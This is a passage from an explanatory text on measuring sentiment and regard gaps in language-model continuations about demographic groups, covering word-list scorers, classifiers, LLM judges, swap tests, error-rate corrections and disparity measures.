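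Counting opinion words loses a lot of information. "Great" counts no more than "good", and a text whose only opinion word is "good" gets the maximum score of 1. But the word list contains no demographic terms, so naming the group can't change the score by itself. Huang and colleagues included the method alongside two more accurate ones for this reason.

Neither method accounts for whom a word describes. In the sentence about the pimp, calling the friend happy raises the score as much as calling XYZ happy would.

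VADER also works poorly on long texts, because its score levels off as the sum of word ratings grows. Ten uses of "good" give a score of 0.98, and twenty give 0.995. Chat models often write long, courteous answers full of positive words, so the scores for these answers cluster near the maximum.

Kumar, Sahay and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Biases*, give an example from a Llama 2 chat model. When the prompt stated that boys are naturally more inclined towards science than girls, the model objected to the generalisation. When the prompt stated the reverse, the model supplied sentences to support the claim, such as one about a girl's natural aptitude and a boy's creative pursuits. VADER scored the two responses at 0.99 and 0.995. A language model asked to rate gender bias from 0 to 5 gave the first response 0 and the second 3.

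### Scoring with a trained classifier

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a word list. Most classifiers in this field are transformers, the type of neural network that underlies language models. A common starting point is BERT, which learned general patterns of English by predicting missing words in large amounts of text. Researchers then fine-tune BERT, or train it further, on texts that people have labelled for sentiment or regard.

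The classifier splits a text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. It passes these through a series of layers (12 in the version that Sheng and colleagues used), and each layer updates every token's numbers using those of the other tokens. By the end, "wicked" in "wicked sense of humour" can have a very different representation from "wicked" in "wicked stepfather". A final step turns the representation of the whole text into one number per label, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

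probability of label k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^z over all labels)

If the numbers are 2 for negative, 1 for neutral and 0 for positive, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the human label and adjusts the network's weights to make that label more probable.

Some researchers keep only the classifier's most probable label. Haq and Saldías use the probability of negative regard. Others give the labels values such as 0, 0.5 and 1 and take a weighted average, which would be 0.21 here.

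These probabilities measure how well each label fits the text, while VADER's values measure how strong the sentiment is. A probability of 0.97 for the negative label means that it fits far better than the others, but the text could still be only mildly unfavourable. "She was rude to the waiter" and "She murdered the waiter" might get the same score, so this kind of classifier can miss differences in how negative texts are.

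The training data also matter. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on sentences from film reviews, and it reached 92.7% accuracy on other sentences from the same collection, compared with 69.6% for counting opinion words. That accuracy may not carry over to generated text about a baker or a nurse, which doesn't read much like a film review.

Udagawa and colleagues tried to fix this for regard by training on ordinary web sentences. They collected up to 50,000 sentences for each of 97 keywords, such as "Asian" and "blind", after removing uses that didn't refer to people, such as "Asian cuisine". That was too many to label by hand, so they had a language model, Mixtral, label the regard in each sentence, then trained a smaller, faster classifier to reproduce Mixtral's labels.

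The new classifier can label sentences differently even when they contain the same words. It gives a neutral label to a statement that not every white person is racist, and a negative one to a report of an assault by three white men who made racist comments. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of cases it finds, was 0.91 overall and 0.82 when rare categories counted as much as common ones. Udagawa and colleagues checked the test labels with two Mixtral models rather than people, so the scores mostly show that the small classifier copies Mixtral well. The researchers acknowledge that Mixtral's judgements may themselves be biased.

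### Asking a language model for a rating

Researchers can also ask a language model, usually called a judge in this role, to score the text instead of training a classifier. They write a prompt that explains what to rate and on what scale, insert the text, and have a program extract the number from the response. A rating r from 1 to 7 becomes (r − 1) / 6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a rating of 3 becomes 0.33.

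The main advantage is that the researcher can specify the question in the prompt. They can ask what the text makes readers think of the woman, tell the model to ignore what happens to her friend, and explain how to handle victims of crime. They can also include Sheng and colleagues' guidelines word for word.

The drawback of using a language model as the judge is that the researcher has to make many small choices. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three prompts and four rating scales. The shortest prompt gave little more than the task and the scale, and the longest added scoring rules, worked examples and a procedure to follow. They used each of the 120 combinations to rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity.

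The prompt hardly affected sentiment scores, but using a scale from −3 to 3 for toxicity made scores 0.31 points too high on average after conversion to a scale from 1 to 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is because zero suggests "neutral", while on this scale it is halfway between the least and most toxic text possible.

A judge model may also label the same text differently on a second run. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) ran 200 responses through GPT-5.4-mini twice at temperature 0. The stereotyping label was the same both times in 94% of cases, and most of the changes were in long texts close to the cut-off.

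### How closely the scores match people's

Huang and colleagues compared three sentiment scorers with human labels on 100 sentences generated by their own language model. The Spearman correlation with the human labels was 0.79 for BERT, 0.75 for Google's commercial sentiment service and 0.67 for counting opinion words. With so few sentences, the difference between BERT and Google's service could easily be due to chance. BERT's lead over counting also looks less impressive than it did on film reviews.

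A classifier cannot match both labels when two people disagree about a sentence, so disagreement between labellers limits its measured agreement with them. In Huang and colleagues' study, two people labelled each sentence, and their average kappa for sentiment was only 0.47.

Results also depend on the kind of text. On tweets, Hutto and Gilbert found a correlation of 0.88 between VADER's scores and the average rating of 20 people, about as high as a single person's. On the generated text in Sheng and colleagues' study, the correlation was 0.74, although the two studies used different types of correlation. Word lists can do much worse. The survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) reports a comparison across 12 languages in which correlations with human ratings were 0.20 to 0.30 for dictionary methods and 0.59 to 0.77 for GPT-4.

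More recent models are very good at rating sentiment. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, their ratings differed by an average of 0.37 points from the average rating ten people gave each sentence on a scale of 1 to 7. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving an average bias of 0.07 points. VADER and TextBlob, another word-list program, had even smaller average biases (0.05 and 0.02) but larger errors on individual sentences, so a small average bias doesn't show that a scorer rates individual texts accurately.

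The choice of model made the most difference. Some models consistently rated too high and others too low, and changing the model alone could shift the average sentiment rating by up to 0.39 points. No model was best throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation from the human average by 37%.

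This was a fairly easy test, since the researchers had asked a language model to write sentences at varying levels of sentiment. But judges also do well on real posts. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026), GPT-5 and three people labelled 2,700 tweets in four languages as positive or negative about the market. GPT-5's agreement with the human majority was 0.80, while agreement between pairs of people was 0.67 to 0.71. The comparison slightly favors GPT-5, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion.

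*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports the highest figure, 99% agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two human annotators on the sentiment of 100 generated texts. However, the annotators, both co-authors, only marked whether they agreed with Claude's label. People who see a plausible answer first tend to accept it, so independent labels would probably have matched less often.

There is less evidence for regard. The closest test is in *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), in which two language models judged how stories allocate status between characters. On 100 stories, the models matched the majority judgment of four human annotators 82% and 86% of the time. The annotators agreed well with each other (kappa 0.71).

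People find it much harder to label attitudes towards a person in less controlled text. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) asked people and language models to label several kinds of evaluative language. One category, Judgement, covers evaluations of people's character and behaviour, so it is close to regard. Human agreement on this category was no higher than 0.19, where 1 is perfect. The language models agreed with a senior researcher more than the student annotators did, but when people agree so little, it's hard to know which labels a model should match. Sheng and colleagues' kappa of 0.67 may be due in large part to their short, simple sentences.

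### Why a good correlation can hide a wrong gap

Most of these tests pool texts about all kinds of subjects and measure how well the scores agree overall. But errors cancel out of a sentiment gap only if they are the same on average for both groups. If a classifier's error is its score minus the score people would give, then

measured gap = true gap + (average error for women − average error for men).

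The correlation barely reflects the part in brackets. Suppose there is no true gap, and people's scores vary as much as those in the invented example about what the woman and the man were known for. If a classifier matches people's scores exactly for texts about men but scores every text about women 0.05 too low, it will report a gap of −0.05, yet its correlation with people's scores over both groups will be 0.996. If random errors alone would lower the correlation to 0.790, adding the error against women lowers it to 0.788, a drop too small to notice in a validation study.

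A classifier's error is group-dependent when it differs on average between demographic groups. One common cause is that the classifier reacts to the demographic term itself, but the error can also arise when the term has no direct effect on the score. Suppose a model describes the man as a pimp in 2% of texts and the woman as a prostitute in 10%, and that people would score these texts at 0.1 for regard while a sentiment classifier gives them 0.5. If all other scores are correct, the classifier misses a gap of 0.08 × 0.4, or about 0.03, between the groups' average scores. It still scores at least 90% of the texts about each group correctly, so its overall agreement with people looks fine.

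A classifier can also stretch or squeeze the scale. If its scores all lie half as far from 0.5 as people's do, they correlate perfectly with people's scores, but every gap is half as large as it should be. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found a similar distortion in a language model that rated responses for bias. The model's ratings rose and fell with people's, but they were lower than people's at the low end and slightly higher at the high end, so the model would tend to exaggerate the difference between a mild case and a serious one.

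Kumar and colleagues checked gaps more directly against human judgments. They gave six chat models pairs of prompts that differed in gender, and asked people whether the two responses in each pair conveyed different ideas. They then compared the answers with gaps in VADER's sentiment scores and in GPT-4o's ratings of gender bias. GPT-4o's gaps ranked the six models in the same order as people did. VADER's gap was largest for Mixtral, which people ranked fourth.

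This result is encouraging for the use of language models as judges, but the test was small. It compared only six models, and the researchers chose pairs on which the two automatic gaps disagreed. Annotators also agreed very little on questions about individual responses, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.20. GPT-4o rated bias while VADER rated sentiment, so part of GPT-4o's advantage may come from measuring something more relevant.

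The choice of measure can also change which cases look worst. For *AccessEval* (2025), Panda, Agarwal and Patel compared 21 models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to versions that mentioned a disability. They counted how often the second answer scored at least 5% worse. By VADER, answers worsened most often in hospitality and least often in finance. By regard, the order of all six domains was reversed.

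The reversal in Panda and colleagues' results is suspiciously neat and could come from a mix-up in score direction, since a higher VADER score is better but a higher negative-regard score is worse. Most of the shares were also between 47% and 66%, not far from what random variation alone might give. Even so, the results are a reason to report sentiment and regard separately and to check the direction of each score.

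The most direct safeguard is to have people score some texts about each group, without seeing the group's name, and then compare the classifier's average error for the two groups. This takes more texts than most validation studies use. If errors on individual texts typically vary by about 0.2, then with 50 texts per group, chance alone would typically shift the difference in average error by 0.04, almost as much as the 0.05 gap in the invented example. With 500 texts per group, the typical shift falls to about 0.013.

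## When the classifier itself reacts to the demographic term

Suppose a model writes "was known for a quiet manner" after both "The woman" and "The man". The two texts are equally favourable, so the sentiment gap should be zero. If the classifier scores the first text 0.58 and the second 0.55, the gap of 0.03 comes from the classifier, not the model.

The classifier's reaction to the demographic term itself is the most direct cause of group-dependent error and the easiest to test for. A researcher can score the same sentence twice, changing only the group word, without human labels.

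### How a group word affects the score

If the happy texts in a classifier's training data mention women more often than the sad ones do, a classifier trained in the ordinary way learns to treat the word "woman" as evidence of happiness, much as it does "birthday".

In a simple classifier, each word adds a fixed amount to a total z, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose "woman" adds 0.2 more than "man". Replacing "man" with "woman" then raises a score of 0.50 to 0.55, but a score of 0.90 only to 0.92. The effect is largest on neutral texts, which are common among continuations.

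In a transformer, the effect of a word also depends on the rest of the sentence. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) studied a toxicity classifier from the Detoxify family that its developers had trained to be less sensitive to identity terms. They used sentences such as "They are terrible" to find the direction in the classifier's internal numbers that corresponds to very negative adjectives. A tiny step in that direction would raise the toxicity score for 87% of 1,000 random tweets, while a step towards neutral or positive adjectives would raise it for none. But when the sentences named a group instead of using "they", neutral adjectives raised the score for some groups and some types of toxicity, and positive adjectives did so in a few cases. A researcher therefore can't measure the classifier's reaction to a term once, on a few neutral sentences,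 and subtract that figure from every later result.

Word lists avoid the problem only if the term isn't on the list. "Woman" and "man" have no score in VADER, but some words for groups are also opinion words. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* scored CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs in which crowdworkers changed only the group. In the pairs about social class, VADER's scores, which range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.43 lower for the stereotyped group. The survey attributes this to the word "poor". In the pairs about appearance, words such as "obese" raised toxicity scores by an average of 0.24.

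### Testing classifiers on matched sentences

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran the largest test of this kind, in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences, from 11 templates. Seven templates combine a person with an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The other four are neutral, such as "I saw my mom in the market". The person is either one of 20 noun phrases, which form pairs such as "my daughter" and "my son", or one of 40 first names typical of African American or European American women or men.

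The researchers were also running a competition to predict the emotions in tweets. Fifty teams submitted 219 systems, each of which rated texts from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or sentiment (called valence in the competition). The teams also had to run their systems on the corpus, without knowing what it was for.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores per system for gender and, after averaging over the names, 144 pairs for race. They used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs is larger than chance would explain. Because they ran 438 tests, they applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 438. The table shows how many systems had each result.

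| What the system rated | Gender: no significant difference | Higher for women | Higher for men | Race: no significant difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |

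Only 5 of the 36 sentiment systems showed no significant gender difference. The pattern for race was more consistent. Most systems gave sentences with African American names lower scores for sentiment and joy and higher scores for anger, fear and sadness. A researcher using one of the 29 sentiment systems that favoured European American names could conclude that a language model writes more negatively about Latoya than about Heather, even if the texts were equally favourable. The 22 systems that favoured women could hide a language model's real slant against women.

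The differences were small, averaging at most 0.03 among systems with a statistically significant difference. Even that overstates the net effect, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the pairs in which women scored higher separately from those in which men did. The largest difference for any one pair was 0.34. With over a thousand pairs, a small but consistent difference can be significant. The t-test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but those built from the same template aren't.

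A system without a significant difference could still react to gender. For anger, the 12 such systems changed their scores by about 0.04 when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as the others, but about equally in both directions. These changes average out over many sentences and pairs of terms, but may not in a study that uses only "the woman" and "the man".

The differences tended to be larger on the neutral sentences alone, as the arithmetic for the simple classifier would suggest. Only 5 of the 36 sentiment systems showed a significant difference on those sentences, but with 44 pairs per system the test had much less statistical power.

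Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace the causes of these differences in most systems. However, their own baseline, trained only on the competition's tweets with single words as features, still rated sentences about women as slightly more positive. Ordinary training data can therefore be enough to produce a gender difference. The baseline's ratings barely differed by race, and slightly favored African American names. Most of the other systems showed the opposite pattern, probably because of the word lists and pre-trained representations that teams added.

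These systems are old, but newer classifiers show similar differences. The 2025 survey ran the same sentences through a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Sentences about women scored about 0.04 higher than those about men, and sentences with European American names scored about 0.03 higher than those with African American names. For regard, both differences were about 0.02, and the survey found no reliable difference in toxicity. Since only the group word changes, the survey concludes that any gap must come from the classifier.

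The classifier's reaction also depends on the sentences it scores. In the survey, differences in regard were at most 0.002 on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about people at work that differ only in their pronouns. A good result on one set of sentences is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will behave on a model's continuations.

### A comparison of four common scorers

Demchak, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, tested four scorers that researchers often use on generated text. They added a group to the start of sentences from a dataset of stereotypes, as in "Females usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic". The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest group averages. DistilBERT here is a sentiment classifier, and the figures for DistilBERT and regard are for the probability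 of a negative label.

| Groups compared | VADER | DistilBERT | Regard | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 genders | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 5 professions | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 3 races | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| 4 religious groups | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.163 | 0.080 |

Demchak and colleagues call the regard classifier the most biased of the four, but in their figures it has the largest gap only for religion. Detoxify's gap for race is more than five times regard's. Detoxify is also the most uneven in all four categories by their other measure, the ratio of the lowest score to the highest.

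The two largest gaps each come from one word. Detoxify gave sentences with "Blacks" an average toxicity of 0.27, compared with 0.10 for "Whites" and "Asians". Many readers find "Blacks" disrespectful as a noun, so "Black people" might have scored lower. The regard classifier gave "Atheists" 0.67 and the other three religious groups between 0.51 and 0.53. Scores for women and men hardly differed. DistilBERT gave both groups 0.412, and the largest difference was 0.018, from Detoxify.

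These numbers don't transfer directly to continuations, because the test sentences present the group as holding an opinion about someone else. "Blacks usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic" describes a Finnish man and attributes the opinion to Black people, whereas the text that follows "The Black man was known for" describes the Black man himself. The experiment shows that a group word can change a score, but not how large the effect would be in a study of continuations.

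Demchak and colleagues also used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a score. In the sentence "He was a butcher for 30 years before retiring", the word "Teachers" placed at the front raised the negative regard score considerably, while "Bankers" hardly changed it. This example is not typical, because the two words gave almost the same score when averaged over all sentences (0.340 and 0.334).

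### What classification errors do to a gap

Errors can distort a gap even when a classifier treats both groups alike. The arithmetic is simplest for the share of negative texts. Let p be the share that is truly negative, s the detection rate (the share of negative texts that the classifier labels negative) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of other texts that it labels negative). Then

observed share = s·p + f·(1 − p).

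Suppose that s is 0.8 and f is 0.1 for both groups, and that 30% of the texts about the woman and 20% of those about the man are truly negative.

- For the woman, the observed share is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.31.
- For the man, it is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.24.

The true gap of 0.10 appears as 0.07. With equal error rates, the observed gap is always the true gap multiplied by s − f, which is 0.7 here. Equal error rates shrink a gap but don't create one, and they reverse its direction only if the classifier is worse than guessing.

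Unequal classifier errors can create a gap between groups whose texts are equally negative. Suppose 20% of the texts are truly negative for both the woman and the man, and the classifier detects 80% of those. If its false-alarm rate is 0.15 for the woman and 0.10 for the man, her observed negative share is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.28, while his is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24. The 0.04 gap comes entirely from the difference in false-alarm rates.

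False alarms affect the gap more than missed negatives do when most texts aren't negative. If 20% of texts are negative, a difference of 0.05 in the false-alarm rate changes the gap by 0.04, because it applies to the other 80%. The same difference in the detection rate applies only to the negative 20% and changes the gap by 0.01.

A large enough difference in false-alarm rates can reverse the result. If 30% of the texts about the woman and 20% of those about the man are truly negative, but the false-alarm rate for the man is 0.25, the observed negative share is 0.36 for the man and 0.31 for the woman. The model would appear to write more negatively about men.

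### Hiding or swapping the term

The simplest remedy is to mask the demographic term before scoring, for example by changing "the woman" to "the person", so that the classifier can't react to it. Dhamala and colleagues did something similar with BOLD, anonymising names before they scored the texts.

Replacing the demographic term with a placeholder usually leaves other clues to the group in the continuation. In "The woman was known for her long marriage to the mayor", the researcher also has to change "her" to "their". Even then, "marriage to the mayor" may suggest a woman, because most mayors have been men. Words such as "pregnant", "beard" and "actress" are harder to replace, and a masking program will miss some of them. A placeholder such as "XYZ" also makes the text unlike the classifier's training data.

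Masking can also remove meaning that should affect the score. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example "You are so smart for a woman", an insult phrased in positive words. Replacing "woman" with "person" removes the insult. If a model wrote such sentences often, masking would make its texts about women look better than they are.

Another option is to keep the term and score every continuation twice, once as written and once with the group swapped. Rickman used this kind of check on care records to choose a scoring tool. Applied to the continuations themselves, it can also show how much of a gap comes from the classifier's reaction. The average scores in this example are invented:

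| | Scored with "the woman" | Scored with "the man" |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the model wrote about the woman | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Texts the model wrote about the man | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The ordinary comparison uses each text as the model wrote it and gives a gap of 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05. With "the man" in all the texts, the gap is 0.53 − 0.55 = −0.02, and with "the woman" in all of them it is also −0.02. So −0.02 comes from what the model wrote, and the remaining −0.03 comes from the classifier's reaction to the term. If the two columns gave different gaps, the classifier's reaction would depend on the content of the texts, and the researcher should report both gaps.

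The swap test works with any scorer, including a language model used as a judge. However, leaving out texts that make no sense after the swap can change the result if those texts are unusually positive or negative. A changed score is also not always an error, because swapping the term can change the sentiment of the text itself, as with "smart for a woman".

The test's main limit is that it detects only reactions to the words that change. The classifier from the previous section, which rates both "pimp" and "prostitute" as neutral, would pass it. To find that kind of error, people have to judge the texts themselves.

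### Working backwards from the error rates

If the researcher knows s and f, the formula for the observed share can be solved for the true one:

true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f).

In the first example, this gives (0.31 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.30 for the woman and (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.20 for the man, which is correct. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a classic medical method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

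The error rates have to be estimated from texts that people have labelled, and small samples give poor estimates. If 100 labelled texts include 20 negative ones, the detection rate is estimated from only those 20 and would typically be off by about 0.09. Dividing by s − f magnifies any error, especially when the classifier is weak. The estimated true share can even be negative, as it would be with f at 0.1 and an observed share of 0.08.

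The worst mistake is to use the same error rates for both groups when they differ. In the example with no true gap, the false-alarm rate was 0.15 for the woman and 0.1 for the man. With f set to 0.1 for both, the formula gives (0.28 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.257 for the woman and 0.20 for the man. The correction has widened the false gap from 0.04 to 0.057.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated this problem. His two "groups" are two language models whose answers a third model marks as right or wrong, but the mathematics is the same. He measures the judge's quality by J = s − f. The second model's true accuracy was 0.05 higher than the first's. J was 0.3 for the first model, and he gradually raised it for the second. By the time the difference in J reached 0.3, correcting both models with the same error rates gave a larger bias than making no correction,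 and the 95% intervals contained the true difference less often. A method that used labels from each model separately remained fairly accurate throughout.

Fiedler found the same thing with real answers to biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but a judge from Mistral made it look 12.7 points less accurate. The judge was poor, with a J of only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and no method worked well with it. Correcting with shared error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points. Correcting with separate labels for each model gave Gemma a lead of 14.9 points, in the right direction but about three times too large.

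On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in J between the two models. Yet with the same judge, shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. A researcher who finds no significant difference between the error rates for women and men therefore cannot safely assume that they are equal.

Asking a judge model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each of 250 answers ten times under three different prompts. On the balanced part of the test set, a model's ratings of the same answer were so similar that ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones. A judge that rates a text about a woman too harshly will therefore usually repeat the error.

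Zhang and Martinez developed a statistical model that can estimate a judge's error rates from repeated ratings without any human labels. It accounts for the similarity between ratings, and it works when the judge separates true cases from false ones well. But the version for comparing two conditions assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both. If the conditions are "the woman" and "the man", the model can't detect a difference in error rates between the two terms, which is what the researcher wants to find.

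### Using human labels from each group

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require separate estimates of the detection and false-alarm rates. People label a random sample of the texts about each group, and the researcher measures the classifier's average error on that sample. Subtracting it from the classifier's result on all the other texts gives

corrected share = q − (1/m) × Σ (cⱼ − hⱼ).

Here q is the share of the unlabelled texts that the classifier marks as negative, and m is the number of labelled texts. For labelled text j, cⱼ is the classifier's label and hⱼ is the person's; each is 1 for negative and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for average sentiment scores if people use the same scale as the classifier.

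Suppose a model has written 1,200 continuations for each term, and people label 200 of them. The numbers are invented.

| | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1,000 unlabelled texts that the classifier marks negative | 0.280 | 0.240 |
| Labelled texts that people mark negative | 42 of 200 | 39 of 200 |
| Labelled texts that the classifier marks negative | 57 of 200 | 48 of 200 |
| Classifier's average error | +0.075 | +0.045 |
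| Corrected share | 0.205 | 0.195 |

Correcting each group separately shrinks the classifier's gap from 0.04 to 0.01. If the researcher instead pooled the 400 labelled texts, the average error would be 0.06, and subtracting that from both groups' shares would leave the gap at 0.04.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method is more precise than inverting the error formula. But it is not always more precise than using the human labels alone. In the table, suppose the classifier missed 8 negative texts in each group and raised 23 false alarms for the woman and 17 for the man. Chance would then typically shift the corrected gap by 0.042, compared with 0.040 for the gap from the human labels alone, so the thousand extra texts per group would make the estimate slightly less precise.

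A refined version called PPI++ fixes this by giving the classifier a weight λ:

corrected share = h̄ + λ × (q − c̄),

where h̄ and c̄ are the shares of the labelled texts that people and the classifier mark as negative. A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weights in this example are about 0.45 for the woman and 0.49 for the man. They give a gap of 0.013, and the typical chance shift falls to 0.033. People would have to label almost 300 texts per group to get that precision without the classifier.

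### How well the correction works

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested nine common statistical tests on simulated data in which the conditions being compared were equal. The tests often found a difference when they used raw scores from a biased judge, but did so about 5% of the time, the intended rate, with prediction-powered correction.

High agreement between the judge and people did not prevent false findings. On ratings from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. This is probably because even a small bias stands out when the judge makes little random error. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 could still accompany a false-positive rate of about 37%.

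Arawjo also gives an example with real texts, 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Six language models rated each essay, and he averaged their ratings. Agreement with trained human raters was 0.66. A standard test on the models' ratings found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). On the five-point scale, the models rated essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low.

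With 30 human-rated essays per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random selections of essays, and it found a difference in 5% of them. Using six models instead of one hadn't removed the error, presumably because the models tended to make similar mistakes. The topics stand in for demographic groups, so the example doesn't show how often judges make such errors about women and men.

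For the correction to work, the labelled texts must be a random sample from each condition. Arawjo warns against using the same texts to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge will then make fewer errors on them than on the rest. He recommends at least 30 labels per condition, which may be enough to keep false findings rare but is far too few to measure a small sentiment gap. If about 20% of texts are negative, a gap estimated from 30 labels per condition would typically be off by about 0.10 by chance. A classifier good enough to increase the information from each human label by more than half would reduce this error only to about 0.08.

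All of this assumes the human labels are correct, but people can react to group words too. The 2025 survey cites a collection of tweets in which crowdworkers marked African American English as offensive nearly twice as often as standard English with a similar meaning. If labellers judge the same behaviour more harshly in a woman, prediction-powered inference will reproduce their judgement. Hiding the group from them has the same drawbacks as hiding it from the classifier. An alternative is to run the swap test on the labellers, showing each text with "the woman" to half of them and with "the man" to the other half.

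## Turning scores into a measure of disparity

Once a classifier has scored the continuations, the researcher must reduce two lists of scores to one result, and different formulas can give different answers for the same texts. The table applies six common measures to the twenty invented continuations about what the woman and the man were known for. In the table, m is a group's average score and p is its share of negative texts, those scoring below 0.4.

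| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | m(woman) − m(man) | −0.05 |
| Difference in negative shares | p(woman) − p(man) | 0 |
| Ratio of means | m(woman) / m(man) | 0.91 |
| Odds ratio for negative texts | [p(woman) / (1 − p(woman))] / [p(man) / (1 − p(man))] | 1 |
| Largest minus smallest group | highest m − lowest m | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | average difference between the two lists after sorting | 0.06 |

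When there is no difference, the two ratios equal 1 and the other measures equal 0. Two of the six measures therefore show no disparity, and only the difference in means and the ratio of means show that the woman's scores are lower.

### Averages and shares

The difference in means has a sign and uses the same units as the scores, so it is the easiest measure to interpret. However, it can miss differences in how the scores are spread. Suppose every text about one group scores 0.5, while half of the texts about another group score 0 and half score 1. Both averages are 0.5, although the model writes neutrally about the first group and either very negatively or very positively about the second. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue against averaging ratings of bias.

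The difference in negative shares would catch this case, since the shares are 0% and 50%. But the difference depends on the cut-off. In the invented example, with a cut-off of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the man's "bad jokes" (0.35) no longer count as negative, and the woman's negative share is 10 percentage points higher than his. The measure also doesn't reflect how negative a text is, so at the 0.4 cut-off the murdered husbands count no more than the bad jokes.

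### Why ratios mislead

A ratio of means depends on where zero falls on the scale. Suppose two groups have average scores of 0.02 and 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratio is 2, which suggests a large disparity. Converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 changes the averages to 0.51 and 0.505, and the ratio falls to about 1.01, although the texts and the classifier's judgements are the same. If only one average is below zero on the original scale, the ratio is negative and has no useful meaning.

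Shares have a true zero, so a ratio of shares makes more sense. But the ratio still depends on which outcome the researcher counts. If 2% of the texts about one group and 1% of those about another are negative, the ratio is 2 for negative texts and 0.99 for the rest.

The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of a negative text are the negative share divided by the remaining share, and counting the other outcome instead only inverts the ratio. Logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several variables at once, also gives odds ratios directly. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) used logistic regression to compare sentences about the speaker's own group with sentences about other groups. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the odds of a positive sentence were 2.53 times as high for the speaker's own group, after adjusting for other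 variables.

Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of shares. Suppose 40% of the texts about one group are negative, and another group has an odds ratio of 1.93 relative to the first. The odds for the first group are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of 1.29 for the second group, which is a share of 1.29 / 2.29, or about 56%. Someone who read 1.93 as "almost twice as likely" would expect 77%. If the first group's share were 2%, the same odds ratio would put the second group's share at only 3.8%. Readers therefore need at least one of the underlying shares to interpret an odds ratio.

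### Comparing whole distributions

The Wasserstein-1 distance compares two groups' full distributions of scores, not just their averages. It is the smallest average change in score that would turn one group's distribution into the other's.

When both groups have the same number of texts, the researcher can calculate the distance by sorting each group's scores, pairing them in order from lowest to highest, and averaging the absolute differences between the pairs' scores. In the invented example, the lowest scores are 0.05 for the woman and 0.10 for the man, which differ by 0.05. The ten differences add up to 0.60, so the distance is 0.06.

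The general formula uses cumulative shares. If F(t) and G(t) are the shares of each group's texts that score t or less, the distance is the area between the two curves:

W₁ = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

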